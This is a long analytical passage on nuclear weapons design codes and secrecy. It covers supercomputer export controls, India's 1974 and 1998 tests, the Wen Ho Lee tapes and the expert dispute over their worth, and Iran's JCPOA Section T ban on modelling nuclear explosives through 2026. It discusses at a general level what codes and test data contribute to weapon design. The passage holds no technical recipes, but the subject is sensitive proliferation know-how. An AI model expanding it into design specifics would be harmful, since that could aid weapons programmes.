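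Sales to China grew quickly after 1996. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a congressional report on China, counts 23 machines in the newly permitted range sold without a license in 1996 and 123 in 1997, with another 434 due in the first nine months of 1998. American computers also reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and in November 1997 Congress tightened the rules.

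### How codes depend on tests

Designers fit a weapons code to past tests, so they can trust its predictions less the further a new design departs from the tested ones. A faster computer lets them include more of the physics and repeat a run many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, but they cannot learn from the computer alone which run is right. Iraq's scientists had reached this limit, since they varied their uncertain inputs without any tests to compare the results with.

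The United States faced a milder version of the problem after September 23, 1992, when it carried out its 1,054th and last nuclear test. Congress then told the Energy Department to set up a stewardship programme to preserve the country's competence in nuclear weapons, and the department planned to keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing them. JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government, reviewed the plan. Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994), in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, describe the plan's basic principle as making up for lost tests with better laboratory experiments and computing. The laboratories would still need past test data to benchmark their simulations.

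JASON also worried that knowledge gained from the tests would be lost. It counted 55 designers at the two main laboratories and wanted a national archive of past tests before they retired. It also asked for fuller documentation of the most important codes, so that later generations could "use them intelligently". Funding for computers followed, including a $45 million contract for an Intel machine that would exceed a trillion operations a second (Goodwin, *Physics Today*, October 1995). The critic Greg Mello objected that JASON was not independent, because many members, including the chairman Sidney Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department (Mello (1995), in *Stockpile Stewardship*). That is a reason to discount JASON's enthusiasm for new facilities, but JASON is not the only source of evidence that the codes depend on tests.

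In June 1998 the Energy Department studied how other countries' nuclear weapons programs would benefit from faster computers, and the GAO published the department's conclusions. The benefit depended on the complexity of the weapon and, "even more importantly", on whether the country had good test data. China stood to gain most, particularly under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers than before because they had just collected data from their May 1998 tests. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so much. A new nuclear state would probably build only simple weapons, for which "personal computers are adequate".

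The House committee estimated that a state without test data needs roughly two to ten times as much computing for a rudimentary weapon as a state with such data, and at least a hundred times as much for advanced and ageing weapons. These estimates don't establish how much the extra computing would help, since a state with no tests could buy faster computers and still have nothing to check its results against.

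A stolen code, unlike a computer, gives the thief some of the value of another country's nuclear tests. The House committee seems to have reasoned this way, since it put China's advanced weapons in the same class as those of the fully tested powers only on condition that China had obtained American or Russian test codes. The success or failure of computer export controls is therefore only indirect evidence about the effect of keeping codes secret. India could replace a Cray with cheap processors, but those processors could not have given it the results of a thousand American tests.

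### India's tests of 1974 and 1998

The denial of computers to India cannot have affected the country's first nuclear test, in 1974, because it was largely a response to that test. Before then, the United States had been fairly generous in supplying them. Around 1963 the Tata Institute in Bombay acquired a large American computer that, in Venkataraman's view, suddenly raised Indian scientists to the international level. It is not clear whether the bomb designers used it.

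By May 1998, when India exploded five devices, its designers had their own codes. Anil Kakodkar, who directed India's main nuclear research centre, said in an interview that one aim of the tests was to prove the capability of "our computer codes to predict with accuracy". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Challenges of Advanced Nuclear Weapon Development in India* (1998), since declassified with most of its text deleted, quotes the interview. Two decades of restrictions had not prevented India from writing weapons codes, and its scientists still wanted explosions to check them.

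If the restrictions had any effect, it should show in the device that India described as thermonuclear. The Livermore analysts collected inconsistent statements about it. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's atomic energy commission, said it was not a full hydrogen bomb and that most of its energy came from fission. Unnamed officials described it as a fission device with some fusion fuel that the programme had been developing for up to two decades. Rajagopala Chidambaram, one of the leaders of the test programme, insisted it was a true hydrogen bomb.

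If Iyengar was right, years of poor computing could partly explain India's disappointing result in 1998. But American designers exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952 with far less computing than India had in 1998. They had many earlier tests to draw on, while India had only one, from 24 years before. The lack of test data explains the result at least as well as the lack of a Cray supercomputer.

The restrictions had also eased by then. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, IBM installed a licensed supercomputer at the same Bangalore institute in 1994 and upgraded it twice in 1997, to 5.8 billion operations a second. No one has shown that weapons scientists used it, though the institute had a reputation for missile work.

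Politics explains the date of the tests better than computing does. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* notes that India's governing coalition had been in power only since late March 1998, and that many observers attributed at least the timing to domestic politics. India exploded five devices within about seven weeks of the change of government, so the devices must have been nearly ready beforehand. Experts the report cites disagreed over whether India had learned enough to stop testing.

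### First weapons and later ones

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a later report by the Stanford group, set out three conditions for controls to work. An important military problem must require the machines, a country of concern must be able to work on that problem, and the machines must have features that make control possible. The first condition fails for a first fission weapon. The Energy Department thought a personal computer was enough, and the House committee called fast machines "not necessary" even for designing warheads in general.

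A new nuclear state can also choose a design that tolerates errors. Drell and colleagues suggested that the United States might one day return to older, tested warheads that were less sophisticated but robust, since it no longer needed the most power for the least weight. A new nuclear state can make the same trade-off from the start, and South Africa did something similar when it built the simplest type of bomb. Drell and colleagues thought that writing even fairly crude versions of the modern codes would be "a formidable task" for a would-be nuclear state, but they noted in a footnote that the first American weapons had needed about as much computing power as a pocket calculator of the 1990s.

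A state that wants a light warhead or a hydrogen bomb has less room for error, so it relies more on simulation, testing or both. Israel probably had more to gain from a Cray supercomputer than any other state. A 1987 Pentagon-sponsored study, quoted by Milhollin, found that Israeli scientists were developing the kind of codes needed for hydrogen bombs but could not yet carry out the calculations. The United States withheld the machines, but in October 1988 congressional investigators revealed that two Israelis had used one. After Los Alamos refused them access, they dialled into one of its Crays from the garage of a friendly American technician and worked on a detonation problem. Israel has never announced a test or described its weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how much the restrictions hindered it.

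China's need for computing grew when it stopped testing and signed the test ban treaty in 1996, because it could no longer check its weapons by exploding them. The United States had loosened its computer export rules that January. Milhollin had objected to such a change in 1995, quoting an unnamed official who asked why Washington should help Russia and China maintain their arsenals.

Drell and colleagues suggest a possible answer, although they were writing about the declared nuclear powers in general. They argued that such states could accept a test ban only if they could still find and fix faults in ageing weapons. If so, better computers may have made the ban easier for China to accept. The ban also restricted testing, which the computer controls did not. Drell and colleagues thought that a lack of testing itself limits advanced weapons design, and that less technically advanced countries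 were likely to underestimate that limit.

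## China and the Wen Ho Lee tapes

In the spring of 1999, American officials learned that Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, had copied the laboratory's main weapons codes onto portable tapes, most of which they could not find. To keep Lee in jail, prosecutors had to convince a judge that the missing codes were dangerous, which his lawyers disputed. Senior weapons designers therefore debated, in public and under oath, what a foreign government could do with the codes.

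Officials were thinking of China, which had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Most of the testimony is therefore about improving weapons rather than building a first one, but some witnesses also considered states without nuclear weapons.

### What Lee copied

Lee, a Taiwan-born American engineer, wrote programs for X Division, Los Alamos's weapons design division. In 1993 and 1994 he moved 19 collections of files from the laboratory's secure computer to an unsecured one, and copied 17 of them onto nine tapes. He made a tenth tape in 1997. Reno and Freeh said the files were equivalent to 400,000 pages and that the copying had taken nearly 40 hours over 70 days. A monitoring system flagged the unusual traffic in 1993, but nobody acted on it. In his interim *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000), Senator Specter, who led an inquiry into the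 case, called the Energy Department "incredibly lax" for missing it.

The files covered all the parts of a code package. According to a prosecution appeal brief excerpted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continuation of Oversight of the Wen Ho Lee Case* (2001), Lee had taken all of the laboratory's significant design codes, including two versions of one of them. One version ran on a Cray supercomputer and the other ran, much more slowly, on other machines. A recipient could therefore have run that code without the kind of computer that the United States was refusing to sell.

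Prosecutors thought a spy who did not know what computers a buyer had would take both versions. They also noted that in 1993, when the laboratory warned Lee that he might lose his job, he had looked for work in six places abroad, including Taiwan and Singapore. Lee's lawyers said he had a work-related reason for making the tapes.

### The search for a different leak

The FBI had been investigating Lee over a different matter, a leak of information about the W-88, a modern American missile warhead. In 1995 a Chinese official handed over a Chinese government document, dated 1988, that described the warhead. Energy Department investigators looked for the source of the leak, and in 1996 the FBI opened a case on Lee. He failed an FBI polygraph test in February 1999 and lost his job in March. Two weeks later a Los Alamos scientist helping the FBI search his old office found a printed list of files,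 which led investigators to the tapes.

The tapes cannot have been the source of the 1988 document, because Lee had not yet made them. Wise reported in *Lee's Free, But Mystery Remains* (*Los Angeles Times*, September 2000) that investigators had found the same small error in the Chinese document and in a US Navy document that had circulated widely in the Pentagon and the Energy Department. The Congressional Research Service's *China* confirms that the government never charged Lee with espionage.

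The strongest suggestion that Lee had passed codes to China comes from a 1997 FBI memorandum. According to Specter, it referred to China's use of certain computational codes and to Lee's "unique access" to them. Specter also cited press reports that a leading Chinese weapons scientist, visiting Los Alamos in 1994, had told others that Lee had been helpful to China. Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at the laboratory, testified that Lee met a member of that delegation in front of everyone present, and that an American participant reported the meeting to the FBI in writing. The memorandum may have rested on better evidence than the public has seen. But the FBI had the memorandum two years before the indictment, and prosecutors still did not accuse Lee of giving China anything.

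### The charges and the plea

In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, all for copying or keeping the files. Some carried a possible life sentence, but for the most serious ones prosecutors had to prove that he meant to injure the United States or help a foreign power. Judge James Parker refused bail, and Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Guards shackled him when he left his cell, and the FBI monitored his calls to his family. In January 2000 one of his lawyers complained that Lee never went outdoors.

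Reno and Freeh defended the restrictions on Lee as the only way to stop him from sending someone a message about the tapes. They pointed out that he had deleted files while under investigation and had tried to enter secure areas after losing his access, once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve. They also said he had met with his lawyers on more than 90 days, for up to six hours a day.

Vrooman testified that whenever investigators discussed Lee's motive, "it came down to his ethnicity". Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's former intelligence chief, denied this under oath, and said his office had given the FBI twelve leads, some of them white employees.

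The government's case had weakened by August 2000, after the lead FBI agent corrected mistakes in his testimony and defence witnesses told Judge Parker that the files were much less valuable than the government claimed. Parker ordered Lee's release, but an appeals court put the order on hold. On September 13 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, a charge that did not require proof that he had meant any harm, and was released. Parker told him, "I was led astray last December by the executive branch", though he also called the offence a serious crime.

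Just before the plea, Lee revealed that he had copied the tapes. Seven were already missing, so there could be 14 or more. His lawyers had said that any such tapes no longer existed. The FBI and intelligence agencies had searched the world for them and found nothing.

Secrecy also kept a jury from weighing the experts' competing views of what the codes were worth. Reno and Freeh said they accepted the plea partly because Parker's rulings on classified evidence would have exposed sensitive weapons information at a public trial, and because the government would have had to reveal still more to rebut the defence's experts.

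### Why the prosecution's experts feared the loss

Stephen Younger, the government's main expert, ran the Los Alamos weapons programme. His claim that the codes could "change the global strategic balance" became the best-known statement in the case. He explained his reasoning to the Senate Judiciary Committee in October 2000.

Younger conceded that much of the underlying physics was public, but said the choice of physics to include in a code was not. No computer can handle everything that happens in a nuclear explosion, so designers have to know which simplifications are good enough. Experienced physicists could "waste a great deal of time" finding out, he said, and the Los Alamos codes recorded the answers that hundreds of people had reached over decades. He added that some of the material data could be obtained only from nuclear tests, and that the tapes held designs of devices that had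 worked.

He concluded that no country could reproduce the contents of the tapes without testing, at least not fast enough to achieve a strategic surprise, however much it spent. He said the tapes could help a new nuclear state design "relatively crude but nevertheless effective nuclear weapons without nuclear testing". A state that already had nuclear weapons could use the tapes to maintain or improve its own and to look for weaknesses in American ones.

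His colleagues used stronger language. Richard Krajcik, the deputy head of X Division, called the collection "chilling" and agreed that it contained the crown jewels of American nuclear science. Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said it would help with anything from a simple terrorist weapon to the best the United States could design, and he called releasing Lee a "you bet your country decision".

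In his original testimony, Younger said the danger came from the codes "combined with someone that knew how to use them", a condition that others often dropped. Specter's summary of his findings quoted that condition but also said the files would eventually let their possessor defeat America's conventional forces. The Globalist's *Shanghaied in Los Alamos* (2000) collected other claims of this kind, including a *New York Times* report that Lee's transfers had compromised "virtually every nuclear weapon in the United States arsenal".

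### Why Richter and Agnew thought them worth less

John Richter had designed weapons at Los Alamos and spent his later career working out how other countries built theirs. According to Time, he testified to the judge that 99 per cent of the information was public. He later told the Senate that he withdrew that figure for everything except the source codes, which he called only slightly classified. He agreed with Younger that some of the data could come only from nuclear tests and that the weapon designs were secret.

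He still judged the loss "marginally harmful, at worst", mainly because the tapes gave the dimensions of weapons but not the drawings, materials processing or quality controls needed to make them. He compared them to an incomplete recipe, of little use without a kitchen, ingredients and a skilled cook. He also thought countries with arsenals had settled on their own ways of building weapons. American experts who studied foreign designs, he said, found them interesting but did not copy them.

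That comparison works for China but not for a state new to weapons design. American designers did not need foreign designs, but a state with no design of its own might find one very useful.

Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979, wrote in a 1999 letter to the Wall Street Journal, *Looking for Spies in Nuclear Kitchen*, that no nation would ever stockpile a device based on another country's codes. He added that the original owner might even have planted an error that would make the copy a dud. In a sworn statement a year later, *Declaration of Dr. Harold M. Agnew*, he said that China had fitted its own codes to its own materials, factories and tests, and that the American codes would have "little or no effect whatsoever" on the nuclear balance.

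Some of Agnew's arguments were weaker than his authority suggested. He doubted that the codes would run on Chinese computers, apparently without knowing that Lee had taken a version for ordinary machines. He also wrote that nobody would stockpile a weapon without testing it, but South Africa and the United States had both built uranium bombs without a full test. His claim about testing is probably right for compact missile warheads, but not for the simplest first weapons.

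Robinson testified that Agnew did not know what was on the tapes and had backed away from his views. Agnew (2000), in *Declaration of Harold Agnew*, called this "a bunch of bull", but agreed that he did not know exactly which codes were at issue. Reno and Freeh similarly objected that none of the defence's experts had reviewed the tapes. Richter had at least seen one of the weapon descriptions. Younger had worked from detailed lists of the files and information about their contents, since the missing tapes were not available to anyone.

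Both sides also had loyalties. Younger was responsible for the weapons programme whose secrets had gone missing. Richter had less obvious reason to play down Chinese spying because, according to Trulock, he had been an important member of the group of laboratory scientists who concluded in 1995 that spying had probably helped China.

### What they disagreed about

| Expert | Value to a state with nuclear weapons | Value to a state without them |
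|---|---|---|
| Younger | Could maintain or improve its weapons and find weaknesses in American ones | Could design a crude, effective weapon without testing, if it had the material, the fabrication skills and the scientists |
| Richter | Interesting, but not worth copying | Little help unless it acquired the materials and industry for advanced weapons and chose to spend heavily |
| Agnew | Little or none, because it has its own codes and tests | Hardly discussed, beyond saying that no state would stockpile an untested weapon |

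Younger and Richter agreed that a government with the codes would still need fissile material, factories and trained people. They disagreed about how much the codes would help a government that already had these.

The first dispute was about materials. Richter said advanced weapons needed four nuclear materials, and that without all four, states such as India and Pakistan would gain little. Younger replied that a basic weapon needed only one or two. Both are correct, but Younger's statement is the relevant one for a first weapon. Richter had also said that a state could build "an old clunker that will go bang" without the American designs, which suggests that a state with the right material could do without the codes. If so, the codes might help a state build a first weapon sooner or build a better one, but they would not determine whether it could build one.

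Younger also thought that the codes carried the results of American tests and could partly replace a country's own. Agnew disagreed, arguing that no government would trust its security to another country's codes until it had exploded a device. Younger was right that the package contained test results no outsider could calculate. But a country using it would also have to trust that it applied to a weapon made in different factories from different parts.

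Officials disagreed about what the tapes contained. Wise quoted intelligence officials who said that the codes were useful only with test data, that Lee had not taken such data, and that "One without the other is worthless". The FBI's announcement of the indictment, however, listed libraries of data from actual weapon tests among the files. Perhaps the officials meant the full records of particular explosions, while the FBI meant the data that the codes draw on. The difference matters because only the full records would let a recipient check the codes.

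The need for trained people was the least examined part of the argument. Prosecutors relied on Younger's testimony that for a group without the scientific ability to work alone, the tapes would be "an immediate capability to design a credible nuclear explosive". That is hard to reconcile with his own condition that the user know how to use the codes, or with American designers' view that a newcomer needed five years to become useful. A state without designers would be no better placed with the tapes than Libya was with its weapon documents. Younger's milder claim, that the tapes would help competent physicists who had little experience, is easier to believe.

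Senator Specter also asked Younger why files that could alter the strategic balance were classified only as Secret, a level of material that officials could send through the mail. Younger answered that weapons information had extra protection, including a fuller background check for anyone who saw it. Hoffman (2000) wrote in the *Albuquerque Journal* article *Lee Ruling Challenges Prosecutors* that Judge Parker saw a genuine "philosophical" debate among weapons scientists. Parker did not have to settle that debate to decide whether the government's case was strong enough to keep Lee in jail.

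### The damage assessment of April 1999

The official study of Chinese espionage did not assess the Lee tapes. It began before investigators found them, and it covered what China had already obtained by other means. The CIA appointed Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, to lead the study. Walpole told the team to separate what it knew from what it did not know, what it could not know and what it inferred.

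The finding was that stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's future weapons by allowing Chinese scientists to concentrate on promising designs and avoid poor ones. This could save time even if China never obtained a blueprint or a code, because it helps to know which line of research has worked for another country. Trulock later also argued in *National Review* that China had avoided blind alleys on which the United States had spent time and money.

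But the team also found that China had not deployed any new nuclear weapon or modernized its existing force as a result of the espionage. For many years China had been able to put several warheads on each of its large missiles but had not done so. The team could not determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from its other sources. *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted an official who said the American contribution was "very hard to figure out".

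In November 1999, at the request of the National Security Council, the CIA made a separate assessment of the missing tapes. The government has not published the CIA's conclusions in the records of the case. The assessment usually quoted covers a different leak, so it is a poor guide to the value of the codes.

### The Cox Committee and its critics

A month after the CIA's statement, a House committee under Christopher Cox released the public version of its report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The committee went much further than the CIA, stating that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, that this put China's design knowledge "on a par with our own", and that the thefts had helped China build and test modern weapons. In *Wen Ho Lee*, a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, Cox pointed out that the committee had not heard of Lee when it finished its work in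 January 1999.

Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, published by Stanford University's arms control centre, objected that the committee gave no evidence connecting China's weapons to American sources and did not compare the stolen information with what was public or what Chinese scientists had discovered. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that theft alone could produce a new generation of weapons without nuclear testing. In a separate article, *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky noted that the committee had not shown that China received any documents containing detailed designs.

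The committee judged that stolen test codes, computer models and data could speed up China's work. The Stanford scholars agreed, but added that the United States had designed the two warheads most in dispute without advanced computers or models. This suggests that codes save a capable state some work but are not essential, even for fairly modern weapons. That is closer to Richter's view than to Younger's.

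The critics had a stake in the dispute, because the committee had condemned security at the laboratories. Michael May, who edited their work, had directed Livermore, and one of the authors worked there. They acknowledged that the committee's classified evidence might be better than the evidence it published. But the main difficulty was assessing how far the losses had accelerated China's programme, which the committee itself called "complicated" in a statement quoted by an Independent Institute critique.

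The encyclopedia article *Cox Report* quotes Hu Side, who directed China's weapons laboratory, as saying that the United States had given away only the fact that such weapons worked and that "Everything else we did on our own". Someone in his position would probably have said this whether or not it was true.

### Why a confirmed theft would not give a number of years

Proof that China received Lee's tapes in 1994 would establish the date of the theft and the contents of the files. To estimate how much time the files saved China, investigators would also need to know what Chinese designers already understood, which files they used and when they would have solved the same problems themselves. Even Chinese archives might not answer the last question, because if designers took the solutions from the files, there would be no independent discovery to record.

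None of the experts estimated the delay in years, and their views, taken literally, range from no delay to a permanent one. Agnew's implies that keeping the codes from China did not delay it, while Younger's implies that a country unable to test could never have reproduced the information.

Saving design time might also not have given China a better weapon any sooner. Its new mobile missile did not have its first test flight until 1999, according to Johnston and colleagues. To take hypothetical dates, if the codes had helped China finish a warhead for the missile in 1996 instead of 1998, the warhead would still have had to wait for the missile.

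The test ban makes it even harder to estimate how many years China might have saved. China stopped testing in 1996, and Agnew argued that only a further test could show whether it had gained from American information. But if stolen information helped China finish its experiments before the ban, the benefit could have been large. Without that information, China might have been left with a design that it did not trust and could no longer test. It would then never have deployed the warhead, so the benefit could not be measured in years saved.

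## Iran and the ban on modelling nuclear explosives

American secrecy law restricts the people who hold weapons design codes, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, known as the JCPOA, restricted a potential user. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In Section T, it promised not to model nuclear explosives at all, whether with a stolen program, a published one or one that its own scientists had written.

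### What Iran promised

Section T of the nuclear agreement, as published by EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, commits Iran not to engage in "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". It also restricts certain explosives, cameras and neutron sources. Iran could ask the Joint Commission, which the parties set up to run the agreement, to approve a non-nuclear use for some of that equipment, but the text allows no such exception for modelling. Section T had no end date, according to Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, whereas the cap on Iran's enriched uranium was to last 15 years.

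A government can enforce secrecy on its own, with guards, clearances and prosecutions, but it cannot stop a foreign physicist from writing a program or taking one from the literature, as Iraq's scientists did. Section T banned Iran from doing either. If Iran complied, its designers would have to work without even their own programs, so the ban could in principle delay design more than secrecy does. If Iran cheated, the ban would cause no delay unless someone detected the cheating.

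### What inspectors had found

The negotiators had reason to single out modelling, because Iran had run a crash weapons programme, the Amad Plan, in the early 2000s. The inspectors' last full account of it, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), concluded that Iran had coordinated its weapons-related work until the end of 2003 and that some activities took place later. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it reported no credible sign of weapons-related work after 2009.

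The IAEA judged that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but noted the "incomplete and fragmented nature" of the calculations. Iran replied that such studies had never taken place. It showed the inspectors a doctoral thesis to account for some published neutron calculations, and refused to discuss its modelling of high explosives, saying that work had conventional military uses. The inspectors accepted that some of the modelling could have such uses.

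Much of this evidence came from other governments. The Associated Press (2012) reported that two unnamed member states had supplied diagrams from the modelling, and that diplomats credited most of the intelligence in the investigation to Israel and the United States. Both countries had an interest in making Iran look guilty. The inspectors found that some Iranian publications resembled the secret studies in wording and in certain figures. This gives the intelligence some support, though a forger could have copied from published papers.

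The IAEA found no Iranian activity it could trace directly to weapon design information from the Khan network. It thought Iran might have benefited instead from a foreign explosives expert who had worked in another country's weapons programme and was in Iran between 1996 and 2001. Iran confirmed the visit but said the work concerned nanodiamonds. If the IAEA was right, the most useful foreign help it identified was this expert's experience. The IAEA mentioned no foreign weapons design code in its findings on modelling.

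### Whether anyone could check

Section T did not mention the IAEA, and Russia argued that the agency therefore had no authority over it. Western governments and the agency disagreed. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, told Reuters in September 2017 that "our tools are limited". He said Iran had promised declarations or access in other parts of the agreement, but he saw no such commitment in Section T.

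Supporters of the agreement thought critics made too much of this. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, argued that the IAEA had the authority to check compliance, had confirmed that it was doing so, and reportedly believed that its ordinary powers covered 90 to 95 per cent of the job. He also opposed a proposal to agree on a list of technical specifications for suspect equipment, because Iran might treat the list as permission to work just below each limit.

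The Brookings commentary made the best case for an outright ban. Since Iran had no accepted use for the listed items without approval, any sign of them in its research would be a serious breach, and diplomats could confront Iran without first proving what it intended. This argument works better for equipment such as a special camera than for modelling. Finding an unapproved camera in a laboratory is enough to establish a breach. But a transport code models a weapon only when the user enters a description of one, so an investigator who finds the code on a computer still has to find out what its owner was calculating.

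Modelling is also easy to hide. If Iran refused access to an undeclared site, the agreement's procedure could take up to 24 days from the inspectors' first request, which is ample time to move or erase files. At Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected explosives experiments, inspectors first asked for access to a particular location in February 2012 and did not get samples until September 2015. In the meantime, they could see in satellite images that Iran was altering and demolishing buildings, but such images could not have shown the deletion of a computer program.

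The ban's legal force did not last long either. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2020 Iran repeatedly said that the limits no longer constrained it. In October 2025 Iran declared that the agreement's restrictions had ended. A memorandum signed by the American and Iranian presidents in 2026 includes a pledge not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). That pledge is much more general than Section T, and each side has since accused the other of breaking the memorandum.

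### The intelligence of 2024

Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies learned that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling and metallurgical research that could be useful for weapons. Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024) first reported this that June. Officials did not know what the modelling was for. Some in both countries found it worrying, while others called it a "blip" that did not signal a change of policy.

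The Biden administration warned Iran privately, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Iran offered explanations and denied working on a weapon, and American and Israeli officials said the exchange had eased some of their concerns. One American official called the warning effective. But Yaakov Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, claimed that several dozen scientists were doing the work "under an academic umbrella", and that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had avoided explicitly approving it so that he could deny it.

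ODNI (2024), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, told Congress in July 2024 that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device". It left out a sentence from its 2023 report saying that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but an American official made much the same statement to Axios that month. In its next report, ODNI assessed that Iran was not building a weapon as of September 26, 2024.

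In *Researchers*, an article for the American broadcaster VOA, Lipin (2024) asked outside experts what the modelling meant. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment, a former Israeli nuclear official, suggested three possible motives. Iran might be warning its enemies that it was ready to go further, its leaders might have relaxed Khamenei's religious ruling against the bomb, or enthusiasts might be testing the limits of that ruling. He guessed that all three played a part. None of these motives implies that lacking a code was holding Iran back.

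### The survey of 157 papers

David Albright, who had taken part in the inspections of Iraq, thought that public sources held part of the answer. That September his organization, the Institute for Science and International Security, published a survey of Iranian research, *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) looked through several hundred recent academic publications and chose 157 on weapons-related technology for close study, with an emphasis on modelling that might be relevant.

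The most common program in the papers on neutron behaviour was MCNP, the Los Alamos transport code, including its variants. The authors described MCNP as subject to strict export control. They concluded that Iran was "disregarding, likely violating" the ban on modelling by spreading the work among universities under academic cover. They also argued that the research had trained a pool of people, some unaware of its purpose, who could shorten the time to a weapon if Iran's leaders chose to build one.

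The use of MCNP is weak evidence of a breach. Gorwitz and colleagues acknowledge that it has many civilian applications and that Western universities use it widely. The commercial uses they list include studies of Iran's own research reactors. A country with reactors and nuclear engineering departments would produce papers like these whether or not it wanted a bomb.

Another problem is that the 157 papers were chosen for their possible relevance to weapons, so their number doesn't show whether Iran's output is unusual. The same search in South Korea or Brazil, which also have reactors and active nuclear research, might find a similar number. If it did, the papers would be no reason to suspect Iran more than either of them. The survey would be significant evidence if Iran had produced far more such papers for the size of its nuclear research.

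Albright described the papers more cautiously than the survey's title did. He told Lipin that they did not describe simulations of a weapon's core, and that "it is not obvious from reading the documents" that their authors were working on weapons codes, but he believed the authors were probably hiding their purpose. His suspicion is reasonable, because two sets of secret Iranian documents, one of them stolen by Israel in 2018, had persuaded him that Iran gave weapons-related projects to universities under cover stories after 2003. The IAEA also found similarities between secret studies and public papers, which makes surveying public papers worth trying. But if a civilian explanation counts as a likely cover story, very little that an Iranian physicist publishes could show that the work is innocent.

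Albright had also criticised the agreement for years. In 2017 he argued that without checks on Section T the deal was "not fully implemented", according to The Tower, an online magazine. His criticism does not make the survey wrong, but it is a reason to want more evidence than a judgement that a paper looks suspicious. The survey is open to the objection, made in the 2017 Brookings commentary, about "inference becoming evidence" in arguments over Section T.

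Gorwitz and colleagues write that Section T was never seriously implemented and that some of its designers thought it could not be verified. If those designers were right, published papers could not show whether Iran complied either, since the most sensitive work would be secret. They partly concede this when they call the open studies perhaps only "the tip of the iceberg". Their survey could have given inspectors a list of laboratories to ask about if Iran had still been accepting such questions.

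The survey is better evidence about export control than about Section T. It shows that scientists in Iran have been using MCNP, an American code that export rules were supposed to keep from them, and that some of them can also modify open-source programs. The controls may still have made copies of MCNP harder to get or left Iranians with older versions. The survey can't show whether Iran has a weapons design code, because Iranian academics would be unlikely to mention one in a journal.

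### Design work on the critical path

Iran in 2024 and early 2025 is one of the few cases in which work on the weapon itself was probably slower than producing the fissile material. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said Iran was probably one or two weeks from being able to produce the fissile material for a bomb. Before the war of June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could make the material and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report from May 2026. By these estimates, work on the weapon itself would have taken nearly all of that time.

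Albright told Lipin that modelling would reduce the number of experiments Iran needed and raise its confidence that a device would work. He added that "we don't know enough about their program to be able to quantify it", though he was sure that Iran could build a bomb in under six months. Levite thought Iran would need at least three to six months. Iran also had to turn uranium into metal and make the parts in that time, so a code could have saved only part of it, a few months at most.

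These estimates start from a future decision to build a bomb, so they leave out the two decades in which Iran had not made that decision. ODNI told Lipin that Khamenei had not decided to resume the programme suspended in 2003. For most of that time the main limit was political, and no computer program could have changed that.

### The attacks since June 2025

Israel and the United States both saw several signs of possible weapons work in Iran, including modelling, experiments on explosives and gatherings of scientists, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. The United States waited for more conclusive evidence, while Israel favoured acting early. Israel's case for war also included a claim that Iranian scientists had sped up their work and were about to meet missile commanders, according to The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*.

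Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and American forces later struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By June 18 the Israeli military said it had killed at least nine nuclear scientists (Michigan Public, 2025). American agencies then raised their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb to between nine months and a year.

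The killings were an attack on tacit knowledge. Albright told Reuters in 2026 that knowledge could not be bombed "but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that the deaths made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument, but they imagined skills dying out over two generations. The loss may not last. If Iran did spread relevant skills across its universities, as the Institute's own survey suggests, it has people who could replace some of the dead, though perhaps not the few who had worked on the Amad Plan.

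Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote to senators in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment, as AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) reported. At the hearing, however, she said Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and "maintained intention" to restore enrichment, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By then a second American and Israeli campaign, which began on February 28, was concentrating on conventional forces. In May the estimate of up to a year had not changed.

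### What officials now say limits Iran

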